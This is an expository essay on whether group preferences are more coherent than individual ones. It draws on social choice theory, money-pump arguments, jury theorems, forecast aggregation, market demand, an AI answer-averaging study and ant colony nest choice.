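# Whether group preferences are more coherent than individual ones

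## What it means for a person or a group to have coherent preferences

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences or judgements into one set for the whole group. Electorates, juries, committees and markets do this, as do AI developers who train a system on many people's ratings. Social choice theory is the study of methods for doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century and took off in the twentieth with the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow and others.

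Preferences are coherent when they satisfy stated rules. Condorcet noticed that voters who are each consistent can have majority preferences that form a cycle. But if people make random slips, combining their answers can remove inconsistencies that each of them shows alone. So whether groups are more coherent than individuals depends on which rule one tests and what one counts as the group's preference.

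### The rules of coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation by an individual or a collective, such as Ann's preferring tea to coffee. Philosophers disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in someone's choices. Those who take it to be a state of mind usually deny that institutions have preferences, but accept that an institution can behave as if it ranked its options. One can therefore test a group's choices for coherence without deciding whether the group has a mind. A person's choices, however, can misrepresent their preferences. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that records a user eating Doritos whenever they are available, though the user may prefer healthier food and be giving in to habit.

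Completeness requires a chooser to have some ranking of any two options, even if the ranking is a tie. A shopper who prefers apples to oranges satisfies it, as does one who is indifferent between them, but a shopper who cannot compare them violates it. Being unable to compare two options looks like indifference from the outside, but a small change in price can distinguish the two. If the shopper is indifferent, taking a cent off the apple will make them prefer it; if they cannot compare the fruits, the cent may make no difference. This test comes from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the standard rules. Gustafsson adds that completeness does not require anyone to carry a ranking of everything in their head. A chooser can work out a ranking when asked, as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing a list of sums.

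Transitivity is the rule that a person or group that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences form a cycle when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But the drinker has a sweet tooth and can taste the difference between one lump and three, and so prefers three to one.

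In a milder failure of coherence, indifference is not transitive, although strict preferences form no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker may be indifferent between every pair of neighbouring cups and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

Menu independence means that the choice between two options does not change when a third, unchosen option is added. A diner who picks fish over beef should not switch to beef on learning that there is also chicken. But some violations look sensible. The same encyclopedia entry describes a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl and eats nothing, but who takes the apple when there is an orange beside it. It also describes a visitor who stays when the host offers tea, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

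One can defend the guest by describing the options more finely. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two fruits is not, so these are different acts. This defence needs a limit, because with fine enough descriptions no choice would ever contradict another. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The guest may reasonably care about rudeness, but it is hard to see why the diner should care that chicken was on the list. A similar question arises when a committee reverses its ranking of two candidates after a third applies. The members may have learned something from the new application, or their way of counting votes may have caused the reversal.

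Expected utility theory covers choices under risk. A coherent chooser gives each outcome a number, its utility, and maximises the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The theory's distinctive rule is independence. If a chooser prefers A to B, they should also prefer a lottery that gives some chance of A and otherwise C to one that gives the same chance of B and otherwise C. For example, someone who prefers a concert to a film should prefer a raffle ticket for the concert to a ticket with the same chance of winning the film.

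For a violation, take a person who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, so as not to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now there is a risk either way. The later pair is just the earlier pair with every chance of winning cut to two thirds. No utilities fit both choices. Set the utility of nothing at zero and write u for the utility of a prize:

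- The preference for the certain million requires u($1m) > ½ u($3m).
- The preference for the one-in-three chance requires ⅓ u($3m) > ⅔ u($1m), which is the same as ½ u($3m) > u($1m).

Many people have preferences of this kind, which the economist Maurice Allais made famous. This independence condition is different from menu independence, and both differ from Arrow's independence condition, under which the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.

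The last rule, consistency over time, requires that a chooser who prefers a plan now still prefer it when the time comes to carry it out, provided nothing relevant has changed. A person who plans every Friday to go running on Saturday, but every Saturday prefers to stay in bed, breaks this rule. The proviso allows for changes in beliefs, values and tastes, so someone who gives up running after a knee injury has not broken the rule.

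### The money-pump argument

The best-known argument for caring about coherence is that incoherent preferences can lead a person to pay for nothing. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and Donald Davidson and colleagues developed it in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with A and accepts the dealer's offer of C in exchange for A and 10 cents. For another 10 cents she swaps C for B, and for another 10 she swaps B for A. She now has the stamp she came in with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The example assumes that stamps and money can be combined in one bargain, and that there is always some sum she would pay for a stamp she prefers, whatever she has paid already.

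The main objection is that she could foresee this. Suppose she knows all the offers in advance, and suppose for simplicity that only the last trade costs money. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) shows that she can then reason backwards. At the last offer, she would trade B and some money for A. So when the dealer offers B for C, she is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A but less money. She prefers C, so she stops there, having made one trade for a stamp she likes better than her original and paid nothing.

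Philosophers have replied by designing pumps that work on people who look ahead. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, had the dealer repeat any offer that the collector refuses. That version has a weak point. It requires her to go on trusting her own rationality even at stages that she could reach only by choosing irrationally. The pump of 2020 avoids this by ending the dealings as soon as she accepts anything. The dealer makes up to three offers, in this order:

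1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

At the last offer, she would swap A for C, because she prefers C to A. If she refused B, she would therefore end up with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. If she refused to pay the fee, she would therefore end up with B. She prefers A to B even after paying a small fee, so she pays it. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. If she would still hold each preference when the option she prefers costs one cent more, she loses a million dollars in a longer version of the scheme.

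She might instead resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to it. Rabinowicz grants that no dealer can exploit such a chooser, but argues that rationality applies to each act as it comes and so does not require resoluteness. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes a stronger objection. At the last offer, the resolute collector holds A but prefers C. If she refuses, either she is choosing against her preference or she has changed it, and if she had to change her preferences to escape, that counts against the original ones. This is a good reply when the chooser is one person, but it has less force for a committee, which can stop the pump without changing its cyclic preferences by adopting a standing order against reopening a question.

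Gustafsson also builds a money pump for independence, which the dollar amounts above can illustrate. The person holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of leading to a coin toss for $3 million. For a small fee, the dealer will let them keep the ticket and make no more offers. If they refuse and the ticket leads to the coin toss, the dealer will offer $1 million in its place. They know they would accept, so refusing the fee amounts to holding a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They like that less than the original ticket, so they pay.

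None of this shows that incoherent people lose much money in practice, since few of them meet such a dealer. Gustafsson accepts this, but answers that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situations they happen to be in. His answer is a reason to treat a cycle as a defect, but gives little reason to fear a small inconsistency that nobody can exploit. The argument also applies to groups with little change. If a committee's majority preferences form a cycle, and it votes on each of the dealer's offers as it arrives without looking ahead, it will make the same circle of trades.

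### What counts as the group's preference

People use the phrase "what the group prefers" for three different things.

A group's preference may be a statistic that an observer computes from separate answers, as in an opinion poll. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* calls this an aggregate attitude. The people need not meet, act together or think of themselves as a group; the current generation of teenagers, for example, can have aggregate preferences. List stresses that the aggregate exists only relative to a rule for computing it. No single agent holds it, so inconsistency should not be surprising.

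The phrase may also refer to the output of a voting procedure. A vote usually decides something, so members have a reason to vote strategically, and whoever sets the agenda has power over the result. Moen (2023), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, gives the example of the French constituent assembly of 1789–1791, which had to choose between one legislative chamber and two. Its three factions were roughly equal in size. Reactionaries thought two chambers would stabilise the new regime, which they did not want. Moderates also thought two chambers would stabilise it, and they wanted stability. Radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would not bring it. The assembly voted only on the number of chambers, and one chamber won. If it had voted on the reasons instead, one majority would have backed stability and another would have judged that two chambers would bring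 it, so the assembly would have chosen two chambers.

Finally, the phrase may mean the decision people reach after discussion. Discussion can change the members' preferences before any procedure combines them. If the members end up in full agreement, the group's preferences are consistent as long as each member's are, as List points out. But a group that recognises only unanimous preferences often fails completeness, because it has no ranking of two options when even one member dissents.

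An experiment that compares groups with individuals has to separate the effects of voting from the effects of discussion. A difference between groups and individuals is an aggregation effect if the voting procedure alone produces it, and a communication effect if it arises because members change their minds when they talk.

Scholars also dispute whether any of these preferences belongs to the group itself. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit hold that a group with a procedure for keeping its judgements consistent can be an agent with its own beliefs and desires. Many political scientists answer that a legislature is only its members. Moen agrees with them, because talk of a group mind hides the individuals who choose the procedure and vote strategically. The coherence rules apply to the group's output on either view, but Moen's argument is a reason not to treat consistent output as evidence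 of a common purpose.

### Aggregation rules and the four possible cases

An aggregation rule takes the members' preferences or judgements and returns one for the group. For a choice between two options, write a vote for one as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. Majority rule adds up the votes and returns the +1 option if the sum is positive, the −1 option if it is negative, and a tie if it is zero. Even with only three voters and two options, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules, because the voters can produce eight patterns of votes and a rule may assign any of three results to each. With more than two options, majority rule compares them in pairs and ranks one above another when more members prefer it. Some other rules return only a winner. *Aggregation* notes that different rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

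*Social Choice Theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science, defines aggregation rules as methods whose collective preferences "may or may not inherit the properties" of the members' preferences. Members may be coherent or incoherent, and so may the group, and all four combinations occur.

A group whose members all have coherent preferences can be coherent, such as when they all have the same ranking, or incoherent, as in Condorcet's cycle. A group is also incoherent when its members share an inconsistency. For example, if three people all have the sugar-lump cycle, majority rule gives the group the same cycle.

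The remaining case, a coherent group of incoherent members, is the least obvious, but a small example shows that it is possible. Three friends compare four restaurants, A, B, C and D, two at a time. Each entry in the table is the restaurant that the friend, or the majority, prefers.

| Pair | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | A | A |
| A or C | C | A | A | A |
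| A or D | A | A | D | A |
| B or C | B | B | B | B |
| B or D | B | D | B | B |
| C or D | C | C | C | C |

Each friend has cyclic preferences. Friend 1 prefers A to B, B to C and C to A; Friend 2 has a cycle among B, C and D, and Friend 3 among A, B and D. Yet the majority consistently ranks the restaurants A, B, C, D, because each friend disagrees with that ranking on a different pair. If Friend 2 had disagreed on A and C, as Friend 1 did, the majority would have had Friend 1's cycle.

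Markets can make a group coherent in another way. List considers a market in bets that pay $1 if some event happens, alongside bets that pay $1 if it does not. If one of each costs less than $1 in total, a trader can buy both and make a certain profit. Such trading pushes the sum of the two prices towards $1, as the laws of probability require, whatever the individual traders believe. The threat of exploitation, which is only a thought experiment in the money pump, corrects the prices in this market.

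### Coherence, correctness and fairness

It is easy to make a group's preferences coherent if they don't have to meet any other requirement. Arrow required that aggregation always produce an ordering and never a cycle, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists as Social Ordering. A dictatorship meets this condition as long as the dictator's own preferences are coherent, because the group always adopts that one member's ranking. A rule that ranks the options alphabetically meets it even when every member's preferences are inconsistent, because it ignores them. It is harder for a group to be coherent while still responding to its members' preferences. The economist James Buchanan doubted that one should ask a group for rationality at all.

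A coherent group can also be wrong. Suppose four bridges have a true safety ranking, and a panel ranks them in exactly the reverse order. Its ranking is transitive but wrong on all six pairs, while a panel with one cycle might be wrong on only one pair. Where a true ranking exists, a cycle guarantees at least one error, but the absence of a cycle does not rule out errors. Where there is no fact to get right, as with preferences about sugar in coffee, we can test only for coherence.

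Condorcet's jury theorem illustrates the difference between correctness and coherence. Suppose each voter has the same chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent, and the voters err independently. Then a majority of an odd-numbered jury of three or more is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. The majority's verdict is free of cycles in both cases, because a cycle requires at least three options and a yes-or-no question has only two.

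Fairness to members is another separate property. One common requirement is anonymity: if two members exchange votes, the result stays the same. Dictatorship fails this requirement, but the alphabetical rule meets it because it ignores all votes, so a fair rule must also respond to the votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options, only majority rule accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike, and always breaks a tie in favor of an option when a voter shifts toward it. Two options cannot form a cycle, so a group choosing between two can be both fair and coherent, but fairness and coherence begin to conflict when there are three.

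## How pooling many answers cancels random inconsistency

A person comparing three options can produce a cycle through carelessness alone. Suppose a wine taster compares three wines two at a time and misjudges a pair now and then. Some mistakes only change the taster's ranking, but others create a cycle. If several tasters vote on each pair and make their mistakes independently, those who judge a pair correctly usually outvote those who don't, and the cycles disappear.

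### How often random slips produce a cycle

Say the true order of the wines is A, B, C, and a taster judges each pair correctly with probability p, independently of the other pairs. The rule tested here is transitivity. The three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles:

- The taster prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This takes two correct judgements and one mistake, so its probability is p²(1 − p).
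- The taster prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. This takes one correct judgement and two mistakes, so its probability is p(1 − p)².

The sum is p(1 − p) × [p + (1 − p)], which simplifies to p(1 − p). A taster who is right 80 per cent of the time therefore has a cycle 16 per cent of the time. Guessing gives 25 per cent, the maximum.

When three such tasters vote, the majority is right about a pair if at least two of them are, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Since the tasters err independently on every pair, the three majority verdicts are also independent. The same formula therefore applies with 0.896 in place of 0.8, and the majority has a cycle 9.3 per cent of the time. With 25 tasters, the majority is right about a given pair 99.96 per cent of the time and has a cycle 0.04 per cent of the time.

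More options mean more pairs to misjudge. With four wines, and so six pairs, a single taster who judges each pair correctly 80 per cent of the time has a cycle 43 per cent of the time, a majority of three 26 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 0.1 per cent of the time. All three members of a small panel have cycles in about 8 per cent of cases. Even then, the majority can be free of cycles, as it was for the three friends choosing restaurants, who made their mistakes on different pairs. Each friend had reversed a pair that was not adjacent in the order A, B, C, D. Reversing two neighbours, such as B and C, would have changed a friend's ranking without creating a cycle.

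Many models of noisy voting exclude such members. In Mallows' model, a standard one, a voter whose comparisons form a cycle discards them and starts again. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* drops that step, so a voter's comparisons may form a cycle and are independent of each other, as they are here.

Pooling makes cycles rarer even when the members are usually wrong. A taster who judges each pair correctly 40 per cent of the time gives cyclic answers 24 per cent of the time, while the majority answers of 25 such tasters are cyclic 13 per cent of the time. As the panel grows, the chance of a cycle falls towards zero because the majority increasingly favours the order C, B, A, which is transitive but wrong about every pair.

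### What the jury theorem assumes

These figures come from applying Condorcet's jury theorem to each pair separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem relies on the law of large numbers. If voters err independently, then as the group grows, the share of correct votes approaches each voter's probability of being correct, which is above one half for competent voters.

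Pooling many answers can make cycles unlikely even if mistakes on different pairs are correlated. A cycle among three options requires at least one wrong majority, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that each of the three majorities is wrong. If each of these probabilities goes to zero as the group grows, so does the probability of a cycle. This result depends much more on voters making their mistakes independently of one another.

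A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes, but it does not make the votes statistically independent. Voters may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same method or sat in the same hot room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such common causes usually make voters right or wrong together. Discussion also lets members influence each other, which matters for the experiments on human groups described later.

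Suppose that one evening in ten, a waiter swaps the glasses in the comparison of A with C, and nobody notices. Each taster is normally right 80 per cent of the time, but on those evenings is right about A and C only 20 per cent of the time. Over all evenings, each is right about that pair 74 per cent of the time, so they meet the requirement of competence. A single taster's preferences form a cycle on about 20 per cent of evenings. The preferences of a panel of 25 do so on about 10 per cent, and adding members does not help, because the swap misleads most of them at once.

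Considering the two kinds of evening separately restores independence but violates the theorem's other assumption. When the waiter has swapped the glasses, the tasters' remaining errors are independent, but the tasters are usually wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes this tension as general. Holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it more likely that some of the fixed circumstances are ones in which most people are mistaken. The entry's solution is to assume only that voters' competence is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones but need not become infallible. The tasting panel fits this description, since its majority is right about A and C on at most 90 per cent of evenings.

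The same conditions apply to numerical estimates. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton examined almost 800 guesses of an ox's weight from a contest at an agricultural fair and found that the median was surprisingly close to the true weight. In *How groups make good decisions* (2026), an article from LMU Munich, List explains that this works when the guesses are independent and each is sufficiently likely not to be too high and sufficiently likely not to be too low, but that real groups often meet these conditions only in part.

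### When the members share a bias

Pooling many answers shows which option in each pair the members tend to prefer. If those tendencies form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, pooling makes the group less coherent than its members.

Suppose that C is the sweetest of the three wines and A the driest. As with the coffee drinker and the sugar lumps, tasters usually choose the drier of two similar wines but often choose the sweetest over the driest. Each taster prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8, and C to A with probability 0.6. The chance of that cycle is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 38.4 per cent. The opposite cycle has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 1.6 per cent, so a single taster's preferences form a cycle 40 per cent of the time.

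In a large group, the majority almost always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. The table shows the chance of a cycle in this group and in two groups whose members make only random mistakes about a true order.

| Members voting | Right 80% of the time on every pair | Right 60% of the time on every pair | Shared bias towards C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 23% | 52% |
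| 25 | 0.04% | 13% | 85% |
| 101 | under 0.001% | 2% | 98% |

Even a mild bias, such as a 60 per cent leaning on one pair, is enough, because the majority in a large vote will almost certainly go the same way. List found similar limits for groups that vote on several connected yes-or-no questions. In *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, he proved that as the group grows, the probability of an inconsistent result approaches zero under some assumptions about the members' judgements and approaches one under others.

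A cycle in a real vote may come from chance or from a shared bias, and with a moderate number of voters it is not always possible to tell which. If 25 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority has a cycle among four options about 36 per cent of the time even without any bias. Harvard's *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (2026), a set of course notes, gives an example of a cycle with 25 voters and four options, a, b, c and d. The majority prefers b to c by 16 to 9, c to d by 18 to 7, and d to b by 14 to 11. It also prefers a to c and a to d, and prefers b to a by a single vote.

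The notes describe a repair due to Peyton Young, which chooses the ranking that would make the actual votes most probable if it were the true one. If every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right on every pair, this is the ranking that agrees with the most votes. Here it is b, a, c, d, which agrees with 90 of the 150 votes and overrules only the majority for d over b. The repair is sensible if the cycle came from noise, but if the voters really do lean towards d over b, it gives them an order that they do not have.

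### Why averages can stay coherent

When people's answers are numbers, whether their average is coherent depends on a geometric property called convexity. The set of coherent answers is convex if every weighted average of its members is also coherent.

For example, three analysts might forecast a firm's revenue, costs and profit in millions of dollars. A set of forecasts is coherent only if revenue equals costs plus profit.

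| | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Analyst 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 8.67 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Median | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The averages add up because each analyst's figures do and averaging preserves sums. The medians do not, since median costs of 3 and median profit of 3 total 6, while median revenue is 10. Median forecasts are less affected by extreme guesses, but they can be incoherent even when every member's forecasts are coherent.

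Averages can also be inconsistent with each other when the rule connecting them is not a sum. For example, revenue equals price times quantity. If one analyst forecasts a price of 1 and a quantity of 9, and another forecasts a price of 9 and a quantity of 1, both expect revenue of 9. But their average price and average quantity are both 5, which implies revenue of 25. Averaged discount rates fail for a related reason, which a later section explains. Franz Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation*, prove general results about when averages and medians of connected judgements are inconsistent, and conclude that the median method, though imperfect, performs reasonably well overall.

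Rankings are not convex either, because averaging a preference for A over B with the opposite preference gives no strict preference. A vote therefore has to round the average to one side or the other. When each pair of options is rounded separately, the group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if no member has cyclic preferences.

### Forecasts that do not add up

Probabilities are the standard case in which averaging works. A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, so that, for example, the chances of rain and of no rain sum to one. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that the coherent sets of forecasts for any list of events form a convex set, so if every forecaster is coherent and answers every question, the average is also coherent.

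Human forecasters often give incoherent probabilities. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two experts on influenza, Amira and Benito. Amira gives a probability of 0.5 that the next pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 that it will not, and Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. Each expert's two probabilities should sum to 1, but Amira's fall 0.4 short and Benito's fall 0.2 short. Averaging their answers gives 0.35 for each possibility, which falls 0.3 short. For a rule about sums, the group's error is the average of the members' errors. If Benito's probabilities had summed to 1.4 instead, the two errors would have cancelled. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, as with the shared bias towards sweet wine.

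A single incoherent member can also make the group's average incoherent. In an example from Predd and colleagues, three judges estimate the chance of one event, of another, and of both together. Alice and Bob are coherent, but Chris gives the second event no chance and both together a chance of 0.6. The average chance is then 0.10 for the second event and 0.27 for both, which is impossible because both events together can't be more likely than the second alone. Even if every judge is coherent, the averages can still be incoherent when some judges skip questions, because each average then comes from a different set of people. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), by Predd and others, presents a pooling method that doesn't require judges to be coherent or to answer every question.

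The method rests on Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi's coherent approximation principle. It replaces the forecasts with the closest coherent set, measured by the sum of squared changes. Amira's 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.7 and 0.3. Bruno de Finetti's work on probability implies that, whatever happens, such a repair improves accuracy as measured by the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome. Amira's total penalty falls from 0.26 to 0.18 if the pandemic occurs in 2019, and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it does not.

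Predd and colleagues tried this on five panels of students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Each member gave probabilities for 34 events, of which 24 were combinations such as "this and that" or "this or that". The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Panel | Members | Original forecasts | Each member repaired | Plain average | Pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
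| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Pooling with repair had the best score on every panel. But it did worse than repairing each member separately on four of the five panels when measured by the gap between the average probability given to events that happened and the average given to events that did not. This is probably because averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, which avoids large errors but blurs the difference between likely and unlikely events. The repaired forecasts were only approximately coherent, because finding the exact solution takes too long for large panels and the program instead repaired small groups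 of related events in turn.

Incoherence can also indicate whose forecasts deserve less weight. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) developed a way to use this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They asked 58 students to estimate the probabilities of four related statements on each of 60 topics. In one set, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The probability of the last statement should equal the sum of the probabilities for each man, and a student whose estimates are far from this may know little about the subject.

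In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed these answers along with those of 2,858 people who had judged probabilities from statistical information. Giving coherent people more weight improved accuracy in both tasks, even after the researchers had adjusted everyone's probabilities to make them coherent. But the heaviest weightings sometimes reduced accuracy, and the method worked less well when the questions made coherence trivial. A person's coherence on one task also did little to predict their accuracy on another, so coherence is a useful sign of what someone knows about the question at hand but a poor test of their judgment in general.

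### Erratic buyers and orderly markets

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that a market can look rational even if its buyers choose at random. *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and the Becker Irrationality Argument* (Peck, 2004) works through the case of two goods. Every buyer has the same income and spends all of it, dividing it at random between the goods. If every division is equally likely, buyers spend half their income on each good on average. With an income of $100, they buy on average 25 units of a good that costs $2, 50 units if the price falls to $1, and 12.5 units if it rises to $4.

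Individual buyers respond to price much less consistently than the group average does. Peck simulated purchases at three prices and listed the results for 14 buyers. When the price fell from $2 to $1, four of the 14 bought less. Eight bought more at a higher price at least once. Yet average purchases across the whole sample fell with each price increase.

Coherence here means obeying the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a buyer who chooses one basket of goods when another is affordable should not choose the other when the first is affordable. Buyers who divide their income at random between two goods sometimes break this rule, but their average obeys it in a large enough market. This is because they spend about half their income on each good on average, and someone who always did that would have consistent preferences. In one of Peck's simulations, the average of ten buyers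 still broke the rule, while the average of fifty did not. The result also holds when the average split isn't half, and for almost any pattern of choices, as long as the pattern does not change with prices and incomes.

Becker's result looks like the wine tasters' but has a different cause. The tasters' votes converge on a real order of quality, which each of them partly perceives, while random buyers have no preferences for the average to reveal. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), stresses that budget limits produce the orderly demand, since nobody can buy as many onions when onions cost more. Shalizi concludes that one cannot infer people's welfare from market demand, even when the demand is orderly. For the same reason, a coherent total is weak evidence that individuals have consistent preferences.

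Becker's argument also holds incomes fixed when prices change. In a whole economy, people's incomes depend on the prices of what they sell. Suppose a farmer grows enough grain for ten loaves, sells it at the price of bread, buys $5 of fuel, and spends the rest on bread. At $1 a loaf, the farmer earns $10 and buys five loaves. At $2 a loaf, the farmer earns $20 and buys seven and a half. A town worker with $3 to spend on bread buys three loaves at the lower price and one and a half at the higher one. Together they buy eight loaves at $1 and nine at $2, although both have coherent preferences.

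In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that individual rationality puts few limits on a market's excess demand, the amount by which demand for each good exceeds its supply. Even if every consumer is perfectly rational, excess demand is guaranteed only to change smoothly as prices do, to stay the same when all prices double, and to have a total value of zero across all goods. Almost any pattern that meets these conditions can arise in some economy of rational consumers. Large numbers of consumers therefore do not make a market coherent without restrictions on how incomes and tastes vary.

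### Pooling several answers from one AI model

One can also pool several answers from a single source if its answers vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They collected 320 answers to every question in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, each giving a probability to every option. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 32 and compared ten groups of each size.

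A model's error has two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average, so that error = bias² + variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, while one whose answers scatter around the right one scores 1.

Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. Suppose squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3. The total error is 0.4, and its incoherence, the share due to variance, is 75 per cent. Averaging three answers cuts the variance to 0.1, the error to 0.2 and the incoherence to 50 per cent. Averaging thirty cuts the error to 0.11 and the incoherence to 9 per cent, so almost all of the remaining error is systematic.

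This is the same division between random slips and shared bias as in the wine tasting, but it concerns a different kind of coherence. The experiment tested whether repeated answers to one question agree, not whether answers to different questions fit together, as transitivity requires. If a model reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, averaging will preserve the cycle and this measure will not count it as incoherence. A critical essay, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that by this definition a rock is extremely coherent. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepts that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name.

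Answers from one model also share its training, so they have more causes in common than the votes of 32 separate people. Averaging can remove the randomness in how the model answers, but not a mistake it learned. It also requires many attempts from the same starting point. This is possible with an exam question, which a system can answer 32 times, but Hägele and colleagues note that it is often impractical when an AI system acts in the world. For example, a system cannot take back an email it has sent and try again.

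## How dividing the comparison among members can make the whole more consistent

Pooling answers does not remove a mistake that all the members share, but a group can avoid some shared mistakes by having each member judge just one option, because those mistakes arise only when one individual compares several. The main evidence comes from *Temnothorax* ants, which live in small cavities such as rock crevices and hollow nuts. When their nest breaks, the colony moves to a new one. Biologists have offered the same nests to whole colonies and to single ants, mainly to test menu independence by adding a third nest to a choice between two.

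### How a colony chooses a nest

According to *Ant Scattering* (Goodland, 2023), about a third of the colony's ants act as scouts. A scout who finds a cavity inspects features such as its size, darkness and entrance width. If she accepts it, she goes back and leads one nestmate there, a slow process that biologists call tandem running. The recruit inspects the site herself and may start recruiting too. Once the number of ants at a site reaches a threshold, called the quorum, the scouts switch from leading nestmates to carrying them, which is nearly three times faster. They also carry the queen and the young, so the first site to reach a quorum usually becomes the new nest.

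In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) modelled scouts that each have a fixed standard. A scout accepts a site if it seems to meet her standard, and otherwise forgets it and keeps searching. Scouts have different standards and sometimes misjudge a site, but they accept good sites more often than poor ones, so a good site tends to reach its quorum first.

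A small example shows why a poor third site makes little difference to such a colony. Suppose 110 scouts are equally likely to come across any site, and a scout accepts site A or site B on half of her visits to it. On average, 55 scouts settle on each. Now add a poor site that a scout accepts on only one visit in ten. A scout's chance of settling on a site is proportional to how readily she accepts it, so on average 50 scouts now settle on A, 50 on B and 10 on the poor site. The poor site takes five scouts each from A and B, but it cannot make either look better, because no scout judges A or B by comparing it with the poor site.

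### What happens when researchers add a decoy

Many animals do make such comparisons. Suppose a shopper cannot decide between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. If the shop adds a third camera that costs as much as the better one but takes worse pictures, the better one starts to look like good value. The third camera is a decoy, which changes the choice between the other two even though nobody buys it. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* notes that honeybees and hummingbirds show the same effect when choosing between sources of nectar.

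The same article describes how Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt of Arizona State University tested ant colonies for it in 2009. They built two nests that each had one advantage. Nest A had a dark interior, which suggests thick walls, but a large entrance that is hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies they tested split about equally between the two. They then added inferior nests, such as one that resembled B but was even brighter. An animal that compared all three might come to favour B, which is clearly better than its brighter copy, but these decoys had no effect on the colonies.

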